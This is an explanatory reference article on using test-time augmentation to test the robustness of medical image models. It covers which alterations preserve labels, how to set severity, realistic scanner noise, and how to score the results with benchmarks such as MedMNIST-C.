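# Testing medical image models by altering their inputs: test-time augmentation as a check of robustness and generalisation

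## What altering the test images can show

Test-time augmentation means running a trained model on altered copies of an input. In medical imaging the inputs are scans, radiographs and photographs, and typical alterations are a rotation, a flip, added noise or a change of brightness. One reason researchers do this is to find out whether a model that scores well on its test images gives the same answers when those images change in ways unrelated to the patient's disease.

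Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) give an example from dermatology in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*. They ran a photograph of a melanoma, a malignant skin cancer, through a neural network that returns a probability of melanoma. They counted an output above 31.0% as positive, having chosen that cut-off so that the network would catch about the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did when they used the same set of pictures to decide whom to biopsy or treat and whom to reassure. A close-up of skin has no correct orientation, and rotating it does not change the lesion. But when the team rotated the photograph, the probability fell below 31.0% and the network missed the melanoma.

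This result is surprising because the training had already included rotated images. A neural network computes its outputs using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually until the outputs match the labels on a set of example images. Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers use data augmentation, which means randomly altering the images during training while keeping their labels. In *Data Augmentation for Skin Lesion Analysis*, for example, Perez, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2018) had 2,000 training images, and their alterations included changing brightness by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and rotating images by up to 90 degrees. Rotating an image of a melanoma doesn't change the diagnosis, and after enough rotated examples the angle should stop affecting the network's output. But rotation is continuous and training samples only some of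 the angles, which Young and colleagues suggest as the explanation for their result.

Test-time augmentation applies the same operations to the inputs of a trained model, whose weights stay fixed. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, note that it needs no extra data and runs on off-the-shelf software, and that developers of medical models already use augmentation heavily in training. This partly explains why the technique is so common in this field.

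### Three uses of the same copies

In an invented example, a network gives a photograph of a mole a melanoma probability of 0.40, and gives four altered copies 0.36, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.33. The cut-off is 0.31.

The five numbers have three uses. The first is to get a more accurate answer by averaging them, in the hope that errors due to an accidental angle or exposure cancel out. The average here is 0.354, which is reported as a positive. The second is to judge how far to trust the answer. The numbers range from 0.27 to 0.41, and a wide spread is treated as a sign of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) provides a mathematical basis for this use. The third is to see how the model behaves by comparing its result for each altered copy with its result for the original. In this example, one of the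 four alterations reversed the decision. Here, "robustness test" means this comparison, done without retraining, and it is the main subject.

Papers often mix the three together. Nalepa, Marcinkiewicz and Kawulok (2019), in *Data Augmentation for Brain-Tumor Segmentation*, cover them in a single paragraph: the copies vote on a label, the voting makes the model more robust, and the copies also help to estimate uncertainty. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), the report of a contest on finding dividing cells in microscope images, lists test-time augmentation among strategies "well-known to enhance model robustness". Such statements are about combining predictions, so a paper can use test-time augmentation "for robustness" without testing robustness.

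If a hospital's system averages its predictions over altered copies of an image, the averaged output should be tested, because that is what reaches the doctor. Averaging also depends on the model coping with the altered copies. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, ran what amounts to a robustness test by replacing each test image with a single altered copy. The accuracy of one standard network on bowel-cancer tissue images dropped by about 43 percentage points. Averaging over 50 copies recovered only part of the loss, bringing accuracy to 55.4%, compared with 87.0% on the originals. The study is a single-author preprint that used images of 28 by 28 pixels and networks trained without altered images, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about clinical systems. Perez and colleagues, who trained and tested with the same alterations on far larger images, found that combining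 predictions from copies or crops was more accurate than using the single original in every scenario they tried.

Combining copies can also change the mix of errors a system makes. *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs* describes a detector for lesions at the roots of teeth that pools its findings from three versions of each image. At a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.30, pooling raised the number of correct detections from 745 to 812 and the number of false ones from 255 to 497, so the share of detections that were correct fell from about 75% to 62%. Comparing the pooled and single-image systems at that cut-off therefore means comparing two different trade-offs between missed lesions and false detections.

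The spread of predictions across the altered copies can be measured without labels, but it doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes on every copy, because identical predictions have no spread.

### Why robustness does not imply generalisation

Robustness means that performance holds under a stated change to the input. A claim of robustness must specify the change, because a model may be robust to rotations of up to 15 degrees but perform poorly under mild blur. Generalisation means that performance holds on new patients and at new sites. A new site brings a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it is applied to. Sites usually differ in several ways at once, and *Navigating the AI tide*, an overview for early-career dermatologists, lists region, population and equipment.

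Researchers use the word "robustness" in different ways. Nalepa and colleagues define it as the ability to classify unseen examples correctly, which is closer to generalisation as defined above.

A network can give stable decisions when test images are altered and still generalise poorly. Doctors sometimes use surgical ink to mark the skin around a lesion that they judge to be cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 finding by Winkler and colleagues that a skin lesion network relied strongly on these markings. Such a network could pass a robustness test with hardly a changed decision, because the ink is still visible after the photograph is rotated, darkened, slightly blurred or given some noise. A bold line probably survives these changes better than the fine texture of a mole. But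 if a clinic used the network to screen photographs before any doctor had examined the skin, there would be no ink, and the network would lose the cue that produced its good test results.

Altering the images could expose this fault, but the tester would have to paint ink onto harmless moles or erase it from around melanomas, and only someone who already suspected the ink would think of doing so. A robustness test covers only the changes the tester includes. The direct way to measure generalisation is to use an external test set, meaning real labelled data from a site or source that supplied no training data. *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* calls for stress tests and large amounts of external data, on the grounds that results on internal data alone often overestimate performance.

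A network can also do badly on altered images and still generalise well. For example, one that fails under heavy noise may perform well at a new hospital whose scanner produces very little.

Altering the test images can reveal differences between two networks that have similar clean scores, meaning scores on the unaltered images. For example, one network may handle darker photographs much worse than the other. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks in ways that differed only in arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. The networks scored about equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently under stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. This happened in every application they examined, including medical imaging.

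They also distinguish two ways of testing a model on altered data. A shifted evaluation alters the whole test set and compares average scores. A contrastive evaluation matches each original with its own altered copy and checks whether the output changed when it should not have. Average scores can miss these changes. If an alteration turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though twenty patients have a different result.

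### What the output should do when the input changes

Judging whether an output should have changed requires a rule for what the output should do, and that rule depends on the task.

A classifier assigns a label to a whole image, such as "melanoma" or "not melanoma". Rotating the image does not change the diagnosis, so the output should stay the same. This property is called invariance. For a model f, an image x and a transformation T (one kind of alteration, such as rotation), invariance means that f(T(x)) = f(x).

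A segmentation model outlines an organ or a tumour by marking which pixels belong to it. If the scan is rotated by ten degrees, a correct outline rotates by ten degrees too. This property is called equivariance, written f(T(x)) = T(f(x)), where f is the model, x is the scan and T is the rotation. Wang and colleagues reach the same pair of rules by treating any scan as one of many possible pictures of the same anatomy, taken in an arbitrary position and with arbitrary noise.

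A tester has to return the predicted outlines to the same position before comparing them. *Style-invariant Cardiac Image Segmentation with Test-time Augmentation* (2020) describes four steps for heart scans: alter the image, run the model, apply the inverse alteration to the predicted outline, and merge the results. It merges them by vote, counting a pixel as heart if at least two of the four predictions include it. A robustness test keeps the first three steps but compares the results instead of merging them. If the image were rotated and the inverse step left out, even a perfect model would score badly, because its correctly rotated outline would barely overlap the unrotated one.

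Adding noise, blurring an image or changing its brightness doesn't move anything in it, so the outline should stay where it is and no inverse is needed. Both rules also assume that the alteration leaves the medical content intact. If blurring a scan makes a small nodule disappear, a changed answer is no longer a fault of the model.

### The scores

The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Two outlines that each cover 100 pixels and share 80 have a Dice score of 0.80.

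A classifier with a yes-or-no task normally produces a probability, and someone has to choose the operating threshold above which the output counts as positive. In the melanoma example, the threshold was 31.0%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases classified as positive at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy cases classified as positive. Lowering the threshold can raise both but cannot lower either.

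AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a decision threshold, so in a robustness test it can stay the same even when altering the images changes the model's decisions. Suppose a darker exposure halves every probability the model produces. The ranking and AUROC don't change, but a melanoma that scored 0.40 now scores 0.20, which is below a threshold of 0.31, so the patient is sent home.

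### From competitions to stress tests

Test-time augmentation began as a way to raise a model's score. Perez and colleagues trace it to a 2012 network for everyday photographs by Krizhevsky and colleagues, which averaged its predictions over ten crops of each image: the centre, the four corners, and the mirror images of these five. A later network used 144 crops.

Entrants in medical competitions began using it a few years later. *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016) reports on LUNA16, a contest to find lung nodules in CT scans. One team, ZNET, flipped, rotated, zoomed and shifted the test data as well as the training data, expressly to improve its test scores. Another team averaged predictions over slightly shifted patches. *Image Classification of Melanoma, Nevus and Seborrheic Keratosis by Deep Neural Network* (2017)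 describes Matsunaga, Hamada and colleagues' entry in a skin lesion contest the next year. They fed rotated, shifted, scaled and flipped copies in parallel to a group of networks that returned one prediction. *Beyond Visual Image* (2022) names them as the winners. The organisers ranked entries by the mean AUROC of two tasks; on melanoma alone, the team came third, according to the scores Perez and colleagues list.

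By 2018 the practice was also being used with models that outline regions of an image. *Segmentation of Skin Lesions and their Attributes Using Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) averages the outputs from altered copies of each picture. Wang and colleagues report that, in the same year, Ayhan and Berens used altered copies of photographs of the back of the eye to estimate uncertainty.

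Around 2020, the purpose of altering test images began to change from improving scores to testing robustness, with stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues and, a few months later, by Young and colleagues. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* (2023) made the procedure more systematic by using five kinds of alteration at six severity levels. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) used "test-time augmentation", an older term from competitions, for alterations that simulate worse scans. Its data include the LUNA16 collection of lung scans, whose test images ZNET had earlier flipped and rotated to improve its score.

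## Choosing the alterations and their strength

To choose alterations, a tester lists what varies between images where the model will be used, finds a transformation that imitates each variation, and confirms that it does not change the correct answer. For example, in a hospital that plans to use a model on its CT scans, a patient with a spinal injury may lie at an odd angle, which the tester can imitate by slightly rotating or shifting the image. A new scanner may have a different resolution or field of view, so the tester rescales and crops. A lower radiation dose makes scans noisier, so the tester adds noise. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* suggests all of these pairings.

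Testers should list the alterations they need before choosing software, because a standard menu of rotation, noise and blur can leave out the most important ones. *CheXphoto* (2020), for example, is a collection for testing models on photographs of chest X-rays. Its alterations include glare, skewed perspective and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen.

### When the correct answer changes

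An alteration preserves the label if the correct answer for the altered image is the same as for the original. Whether it does depends on the task as well as the alteration. Maior, Santana and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural network model based on radiological images to support COVID-19 diagnosis*, point out that rotating and flipping are generally safe when the task is to distinguish cats from dogs, but not when it is to distinguish a 6 from a 9.

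**Flipping** shows the problem most clearly. The heart normally lies on the left side of the chest, and flipping a chest film moves it to the right. *Diagnosis of Dextrocardia with a Pictorial Rendition of Terminology and Diagnosis* includes films of babies with dextrocardia, in which the heart lies on the right. In one, the liver and stomach have changed sides too, and a flipped film of a healthy baby would look much the same. A model for checking the heart's position should therefore change its answer when the film is flipped, but one for detecting pneumonia should not. *CELM*, which describes a detector for enlarged hearts, accepts flips on the grounds that a mirrored film is still valid for diagnosing most cases.

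A flip that preserves the label may still produce an image that would not occur in practice. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) justifies flipping on the grounds that some X-rays show the patient from the back and the files do not always record the direction. In a hospital where the images are always the right way round, failure on flipped X-rays is little evidence of how the model will perform. Flipping is easier to justify for photographs of the retina, because left and right eyes are roughly mirror images. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) used this symmetry to make every right eye look like a left one, so a flip there imitates a photograph of the other eye.

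Some labels name a side of the body. The CT images in *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) have eleven possible labels, including left and right kidney, lung and femur. Flipping turns a left kidney into a right one, so a tester must either leave out flips or swap the expected labels. Turning images upside down is even harder to justify. *Image Augmentation Techniques for Mammogram Analysis* notes that the top and bottom of an image are not always interchangeable.

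**Rotation** imitates a change in the position of the patient or the camera. Any angle is plausible for a close-up of skin, but a chest film is rarely tilted by more than a few degrees. Rotation changes the label only when orientation is part of the answer. In *Prediction of Geometric Transformation on Cardiac MRI via Convolutional Neural Network* (2022), the network's task was to recognise flips and quarter turns of heart scans, so these could not be used as alterations. A 10-degree rotation was acceptable and imitated the slight skew of scans in practice.

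**Scaling** imitates a camera held nearer or further away, a different magnification, or a larger or smaller patient. It changes the label when size is part of the diagnosis. The reference list for the LUNA16 lung scans includes only nodules larger than 3 mm. Shrinking a scan to 80% turns a 3.5 mm nodule into a 2.8 mm one, too small for the list, unless the tester also corrects the pixel size recorded in the file. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, a study of heart failure, used a fisheye distortion in training, an uneven scaling that magnifies the middle of a picture relative to its edges. A strong fisheye distortion could make a normal heart look enlarged. The researchers kept all their alterations mild and inspected samples by eye to avoid deforming the heart.

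**Lower resolution** removes fine detail but leaves the heart the same size in the picture. It imitates an image from an older scanner, or a file that someone has shrunk and enlarged again. **Blur** also removes detail, and imitates movement or poor focus. Both preserve the label only while the finding is still visible, so an image showing a large pool of fluid around the lung can be blurred far more than one showing a hairline fracture.

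Changing **brightness and contrast** imitates differences in exposure and lighting, and moderate changes to a photograph or radiograph don't alter the diagnosis. CT pixel values, however, have a fixed meaning. On the Hounsfield scale (HU), water is 0 and air is about -1000. Adding 50 HU to every pixel changes which tissues the values represent, and a properly calibrated scanner wouldn't produce that shift. But many models receive CT as a greyscale image made with a chosen window, the range of Hounsfield values spread between black and white. For these models, changing brightness or contrast imitates choosing a different window.

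Colour needs more care because it is one of the criteria for diagnosis in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* (2026) left colour unaltered in training on skin lesions for this reason, though it adds that varying the colours in training can help melanoma classifiers. A slight tint over the whole picture, such as a different lamp might give, probably preserves the diagnosis, but turning a brown lesion blue-black may change it.

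### Matching noise to the scanner

Gaussian noise is usually the default. It adds to each pixel a random number drawn from a bell curve. These numbers are unrelated between neighbouring pixels and have the same spread in bright and dark areas. Real noise depends on how the machine forms its image. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* lists Rician noise for MRI, Poisson noise for plain X-ray, and speckle for ultrasound, where scattered sound waves produce a grainy pattern.

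Rician noise arises because an MRI scanner measures two components of the signal at each point, each with its own Gaussian noise, and the image shows their combined magnitude. If A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the two noise values, the pixel is

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²)

Where the signal is strong, this is almost the same as adding Gaussian noise to A. In the black background around the head, A is 0, but M can't be negative and averages about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the noise. So real noise turns the background grey, while Gaussian noise only makes its values vary around 0. A network that uses the dark background to find the edge of the head might work on images with added Gaussian noise and still fail on a noisy scan.

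Poisson noise arises because an X-ray detector counts photons. If a pixel should receive N photons on average, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of √N. For 10,000 photons, that is 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, it is 50 out of 2,500, or 2%. Relative noise is also higher behind dense tissue such as the spine, where fewer photons get through. Gaussian noise with a single setting for the whole film does not reproduce this variation.

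CT also begins with photon counts, but a computer then reconstructs each slice from readings at many angles. Each reading affects all the pixels along the path of its beam, so an error in one reading spreads across the slice. This gives neighbouring pixels related errors, which appear as texture and streaks in the noise. A network can reduce unrelated errors by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but averaging works less well on errors that neighbours share. Imitating this structure requires either a physical simulation of the scanner or a generative model, which is why *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* uses a CT simulator.

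It is less clear how much the extra realism helps. The same paper cites a 2019 study by Omigbodun and colleagues in which networks detected lung nodules no better after training on physically simulated CT noise than after training on Gaussian noise. But that study covered only one task, and it concerned training. Someone testing robustness wants to know what dose or scanner would cause a given fall in performance, and can't learn that from noise that no scanner produces. Published tests are often only partly realistic. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses Rician noise for MRI and speckle for ultrasound, but plain Poisson noise for CT, and it also applies Gaussian noise to every kind of image.

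### Side effects that look like fragility

Rotating an image by 15 degrees places the new grid points between the original pixels, so the software has to estimate their values by interpolation. *Fully Convolutional Network for the Semantic Segmentation of Medical Images* (Huang, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three usual methods in the context of enlarging a network's internal maps: copying the nearest pixel, blending the neighbours linearly (bilinear), or fitting a cubic curve. Blending softens edges and suppresses noise. A new point midway between four pixels gets their average, which halves the standard deviation of any independent noise. The smoothing may then change a network's output in a way that looks like an effect of the angle.

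Reference outlines need the nearest-pixel method, because a blend of "tumour" (1) and "not tumour" (0) gives fractions that are neither.

Rotation also leaves four empty corners, which software commonly fills with black. The network may never have seen black corners in training, although in dermoscopy it may have, because the instrument's round field of view leaves dark corners on some photographs.

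The tester can remove the corners by cropping. Suppose the image is a square with side 1 and the turn is θ degrees. An upright square of side s, centred on the same point, just fits inside the turned image when s(cos θ + sin θ) = 1, so

s = 1/(cos θ + sin θ)

At 15 degrees, cos θ is 0.966 and sin θ is 0.259, so s is 0.816. The crop keeps about 82% of the side length and 67% of the area. It keeps 85% of the area at 5 degrees and half at 45 degrees.

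Cropping can remove a lesion near the edge, and if the software enlarges the crop to the size the network expects, everything in it grows by 22%. That is well outside the 95% to 105% zoom that *CELM* considers realistic for chest films. Maior and colleagues also crop this way when they rotate films by up to 10 degrees, zooming in just enough to avoid padding the corners. For a square film at 10 degrees, that zoom would be about 16%. If the original image is larger than the network's input, the tester can avoid both problems by cropping last. *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images* does this with heart scans, so surrounding tissue fills what would have been black borders.

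Controls can separate the effect of the angle from the effects of cropping and interpolation. To control for cropping, the tester crops every image in the same way, including the unrotated ones. To isolate interpolation, the tester rotates the image by 15 degrees and back before cropping, which leaves it upright but interpolated twice. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the original images, 88% after cropping alone, 87% after rotation forth and back with cropping, and 80% after a single rotation with cropping. Cropping explains 2 points of the total fall. Interpolation explains about 1, probably less for a single rotation, which leaves roughly 7 for the angle itself. Quarter turns of a square image need no control, because every pixel lands exactly on a grid point and no empty corners appear.

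Changing the brightness can cause a similar problem. Ordinary pictures store values from 0 to 255, and software cuts off anything higher. Multiplying by 1.9 turns every pixel above 134 pure white, so all detail in those areas is lost, and a doctor couldn't recover it either. Conversely, some systems rescale each image to a fixed mean and spread before the network receives it. This cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast, except where values were cut off, so the network seems perfectly robust to a change that never reached it. The tester should alter the image as it enters the whole system, before any rescaling.

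### MedMNIST-C and what followed it

Instead of building every alteration, a tester can start from a published set. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, made one for 12 public collections of small medical images covering nine kinds of imaging. They call the alterations corruptions and sort them into five groups: digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific. JPEG compression and pixelation apply to every collection. The rest depend on what goes wrong with that kind of image:

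| Images | Corruptions besides JPEG and pixelation |
|---|---|
| Tissue slides and blood cells | Stain deposits, air bubbles, defocus and motion blur, brightness, contrast, saturation |
| Chest X-ray and abdominal CT | Four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction |
| Skin lesions | Four kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, black corners, overlaid characters |
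| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, brightness, lower contrast |

Each corruption has five severity levels, with strengths set separately for each collection. A brightness factor, for example, might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5.

Such a test is worth running because networks with similar accuracy on clean images can differ much more on corrupted ones. Two of the networks, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 79.8% and 78.9% on clean images, but 59.4% and 72.0% on corrupted images.

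When Di Salvo and colleagues used all the corruptions in training as well as testing, the mean AUROC on the corrupted test images rose by 9.2 points. When they left the tested group of corruptions out of training, the gain was 4.0 points, barely more than the 3.9 from a generic augmentation method. More than half of the apparent gain therefore came from training on the same kinds of corruption used in the test. A tester who knows how a model was trained should include alterations that were not used in its training.

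MedMNIST-C lacks rotation, flipping and scaling, and none of its collections is MRI. It also adds noise directly to the CT images, so the noise doesn't have the spatial structure of real CT noise.

Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, criticise MedMNIST-C for using low-resolution images and for tailoring the corruptions to each kind of imaging. Their companion set, MediMeta-C, applies the same seven corruptions at five levels to five collections of larger images, giving 175 altered test sets. A shared list makes it easier to compare results for chest films and blood cells, but some of the corruptions, such as zoom blur on a mammogram, have no obvious real-world cause. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses MediMeta-C to test how well vision-language models judge image quality.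 *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* tests small networks with MedMNIST-C, using 11 corruptions for blood cells and tissue and 15 for skin.

The largest recent set is by Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, with 12 general alterations and 28 specific to one kind of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT and acoustic shadows in ultrasound. They report that 9 of the 15 alterations most damaging to segmentation were specific ones, and conclude that standard tests may underestimate the risks. This count is weak evidence, because their segmentation tests used only 19 types of alteration, and 15 of those are on the list. Their scores for individual datasets are more informative. For the two models with all weights retrained, the specific alterations did more damage than the general ones on skin lesions and two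 glaucoma tasks, but less on brain tumour MRI and endoscopy, so a tester needs both kinds.

### Setting the strength

Library defaults are the easiest way to set severity, and they let other groups repeat the test exactly. The University of Bamberg, for example, distributes the MedMNIST-C corruptions with predefined intensities. But defaults are not guaranteed to match any particular clinic, and the strength of the same operation can vary enormously. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (2026) used MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, to make brain scans almost unusable so that a model would learn to cope with a ruined input. Its contrast multipliers were between 0 and 0.1 or between 10 and 30, whereas *CheXphoto* used 0.83 and 1.1. Noise settings are even harder to compare, because a standard deviation of 0.01 can't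 be interpreted without knowing how the software has scaled the pixel values.

Experts can rule out unrealistic settings. For *CheXphoto*, a physician verified that the altered films were still good enough for diagnosis, which also checked that the labels still applied. But judging whether an image is readable doesn't show how often such images occur, and chosen ranges differ. For chest films, *CELM* rotates images by up to 5 degrees and Maior and colleagues by up to 10. Some published ranges are not based on judgements of realism. *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images* rotates heart scans by up to 30 degrees because a search over training settings selected that range, and a range that is useful in training may be wider than the variation seen in the clinic.

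The third way is to measure the range in local data. *Deep learning based automated diagnosis of bone metastases* limited its shifts of bone scans to 10 pixels sideways and 4 up or down, based on the distribution of radiation dosage in its own images. For noise, the tester can measure the standard deviation in a uniform patch of tissue on a few hundred recent scans. In an invented example, the median is 12 HU and the 95th percentile is 20 HU. To make a typical scan as noisy as one at the 95th percentile, the tester would need to add noise of 16 HU, not the difference of 8 HU, because the squares of independent noise levels add: 12² + 16² = 20².

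*Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* uses measured noise to weight each severity level. An earlier MRI benchmark had given its five levels fixed weights of (2/3)ˢ, where s is the level, so the two strongest levels made up 19% of the score. In the LUNA16 scans, the most common noise level was 4 HU, and noisier scans quickly became rare. The weights were therefore 0.221 for noise of 10 HU, 0.044 for 20 HU, 0.006 for 50 HU and zero from 100 HU upwards, so a model that fails at 200 HU does not get a lower score.

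Local measurement is reasonable if future images resemble the sample, but the tester may be worried about a scanner the hospital doesn't yet own. Of the three methods, it is the best for deciding which levels represent normal use. It makes sense to add one or two levels beyond the local range to find where the model fails, to have a physician confirm that those images are still readable, and to report their results separately.

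Cui and colleagues set severity by how much the picture changes. They measure this with SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images, and search for settings that bring each alteration into a fixed range for each level, from 0.90 to 0.98 at level 1 down to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. This puts blur and noise on a common scale, but the scale doesn't measure medical importance. A small rotation shifts almost every edge and lowers SSIM without affecting the diagnosis, whereas erasing a small nodule could change the diagnosis but hardly changes SSIM.

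### Asking readers whether the images look real

A tester can check whether altered images could pass for real ones by showing them to radiologists in a blinded experiment. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Sybil*, an audit of the Sybil model, which predicts a person's risk of lung cancer over six years from one CT scan. They used a generative model to replace lung nodules with healthy-looking tissue. Two board-certified radiologists then looked at 40 small cubes cut from scans, 20 of real healthy tissue and 20 in which a nodule had been removed, and said which were real. Their accuracy was about 57%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

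With so few cubes, this does not prove that the edits were undetectable. Even if all 80 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 68%, so the radiologists may have been able to spot some of them. They also tended to answer "real". Sobieski and colleagues take this as a sign of good edits, but a reader who calls everything real scores 50% on such a set whatever the quality of the edits. Telling readers that half the images are altered, or showing them pairs and asking which image is altered, would reduce this problem.

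A robustness test can reuse only the checking method. Removing a nodule removes the evidence for cancer, so Sybil's prediction should change, whereas a robustness test needs alterations that leave the correct answer unchanged. It also needs different comparison images. To check simulated low-dose noise, a tester would mix scans with added noise and real scans of the same noise level, since anyone can tell a noisy scan from a clean one. The tester can then ask the same readers for the diagnosis, because an altered image may look real but no longer show the finding.

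## Running the test and scoring the result

Once the tester has chosen the alterations and their strengths, running the test takes six steps. Most of them ensure that the tester knows why an output changes.

### The steps in order

1. Freeze the model and the operating threshold. The weights, software version and preprocessing must stay the same throughout. Young and colleagues set a separate threshold for each collection of photographs and kept it for the altered copies. Choosing a new threshold on the altered copies would hide some of the changes the tester wants to find.

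2. Run the original images and record the clean score. It is worth running them twice, because some systems give different answers to the same input. If 2% of decisions change between two runs on identical images, a change of 3% under mild blur means little. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, normally choose their words partly at random. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, set this randomness to its minimum before testing four such models on brain scans.

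3. Alter the image as it comes from the scanner or camera, then run the whole system on it, including the preprocessing.

4. Apply one transformation at a time, from the mildest level to the strongest. If a copy is both darker and blurred, the tester can't tell which change caused a failure. Noise and other random alterations need several random draws per image.

5. Save one row for each patient and copy, with the transformation, the level, the random draw, the model's raw probability or outline, and the decision. The tester can compute any average from these rows later, but can't recover the rows from an average.

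6. Try a few combinations of transformations.

The order of alteration and preprocessing is easy to get partly wrong. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* altered the CT scans before resampling them and applying the window. In *ROOD-MRI*, a set of tools for testing models that segment brain MRI, Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) also altered the scans before resampling them and rescaling their brightness. But they had already corrected the original scans for bias field, a gradual drift in brightness across an MRI scan, and one of their alterations adds such a drift. The added drift therefore reached the network uncorrected. A hospital system that includes the correction would remove much of the drift before the network received the image, so this part of the test would overstate the network's weakness.

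Some models take several images of the same patient at once, and the tester has to decide which to alter. *MID* (2026) describes a prostate MRI test that added ghosting, noise and motion to the T2-weighted images, which show the anatomy, but left the accompanying diffusion maps unaltered. This is realistic for motion, because the scanner acquires the two series separately and the patient may move during only one of them. The tester should normally rotate both series, because rotating only one means the test also measures the effect of misalignment.

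Testing only one strong level of alteration saves time and sometimes loses little information. *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* found that performance changed steadily with severity, so it reported only one level in each direction. *Stage-Aware Swin-Enhanced nnU-Net v2 for Robust Polyp Segmentation*, a study of networks that outline growths in the bowel, tested 18 combinations of corruption and severity and found a few small exceptions to this pattern at the milder levels. A full set of levels also shows the severity at which a model starts to fail.

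Five transformations at five levels give 25 altered test sets, and testing every pair at every combination of levels would add another 250. It is sensible to test only the pairs that occur together in practice, such as noise and blur in a film taken at the bedside. The tester should apply transformations in the order they arise, because blurring an image after adding noise would smooth the noise away. That order is the patient's position, blur from movement, noise from the detector, and compression of the file.

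Combinations are worth testing because the effects of separate alterations may not add up. Suppose noise alone lowers the Dice score by 0.02 and blur alone by 0.03, but both together lower it by 0.12. Separate tests would not have shown the extra 0.07. *ROI-SSIM guided framework for 3D knee MRI reconstruction under artifact degradation* tests seven types of artefact, both singly and in mixtures.

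### The degradation score

Five severity levels give five scores for each transformation, and a tester who wants to compare ten transformations needs a summary. Boone and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the falls from the clean score, which this reference calls the degradation score:

D = Σ wₛ(C − Mₛ) / Σ wₛ, with wₛ = (2/3)ˢ

Here C is the clean score, Mₛ is the mean score at severity level s, and both sums run from s = 1 to s = 5. A higher D means a less robust model. In an invented example, a model has a clean Dice score of 0.90:

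| Severity level | Dice score | Fall from 0.90 | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.667 | 38% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.444 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.296 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.198 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.132 | 8% |

Multiplying each fall by its weight and adding the results gives 0.136. The weights add up to 1.737, so D is 0.136 / 1.737, or about 0.078. The unweighted average of the five falls is 0.144, nearly twice as large. Level 5 contributes 39% of the score despite its small weight, because the fall there is large.

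The weights reflect an assumption about how common each severity level is. Each level counts two-thirds as much as the one before, so level 5 counts about a fifth as much as level 1. Boone and colleagues chose decreasing weights because extreme cases are less likely in practice, but they did not measure how much less likely. They also set the levels themselves, by looking at images and using their experience, because they lacked quantitative studies. They write that the weights should ideally match the distribution of severities across hospitals.

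With the noise-based weights from *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (0.221, 0.044 and 0.006, then zero), the five falls in the example give a degradation score of 0.015. The same model on the same images can score 0.015, 0.078 or 0.144, depending on the weights. The lowest score may describe ordinary use most fairly, but it leaves out the collapse at levels 4 and 5, where the weights are zero. A report should include the five separate scores and the weights along with the summary.

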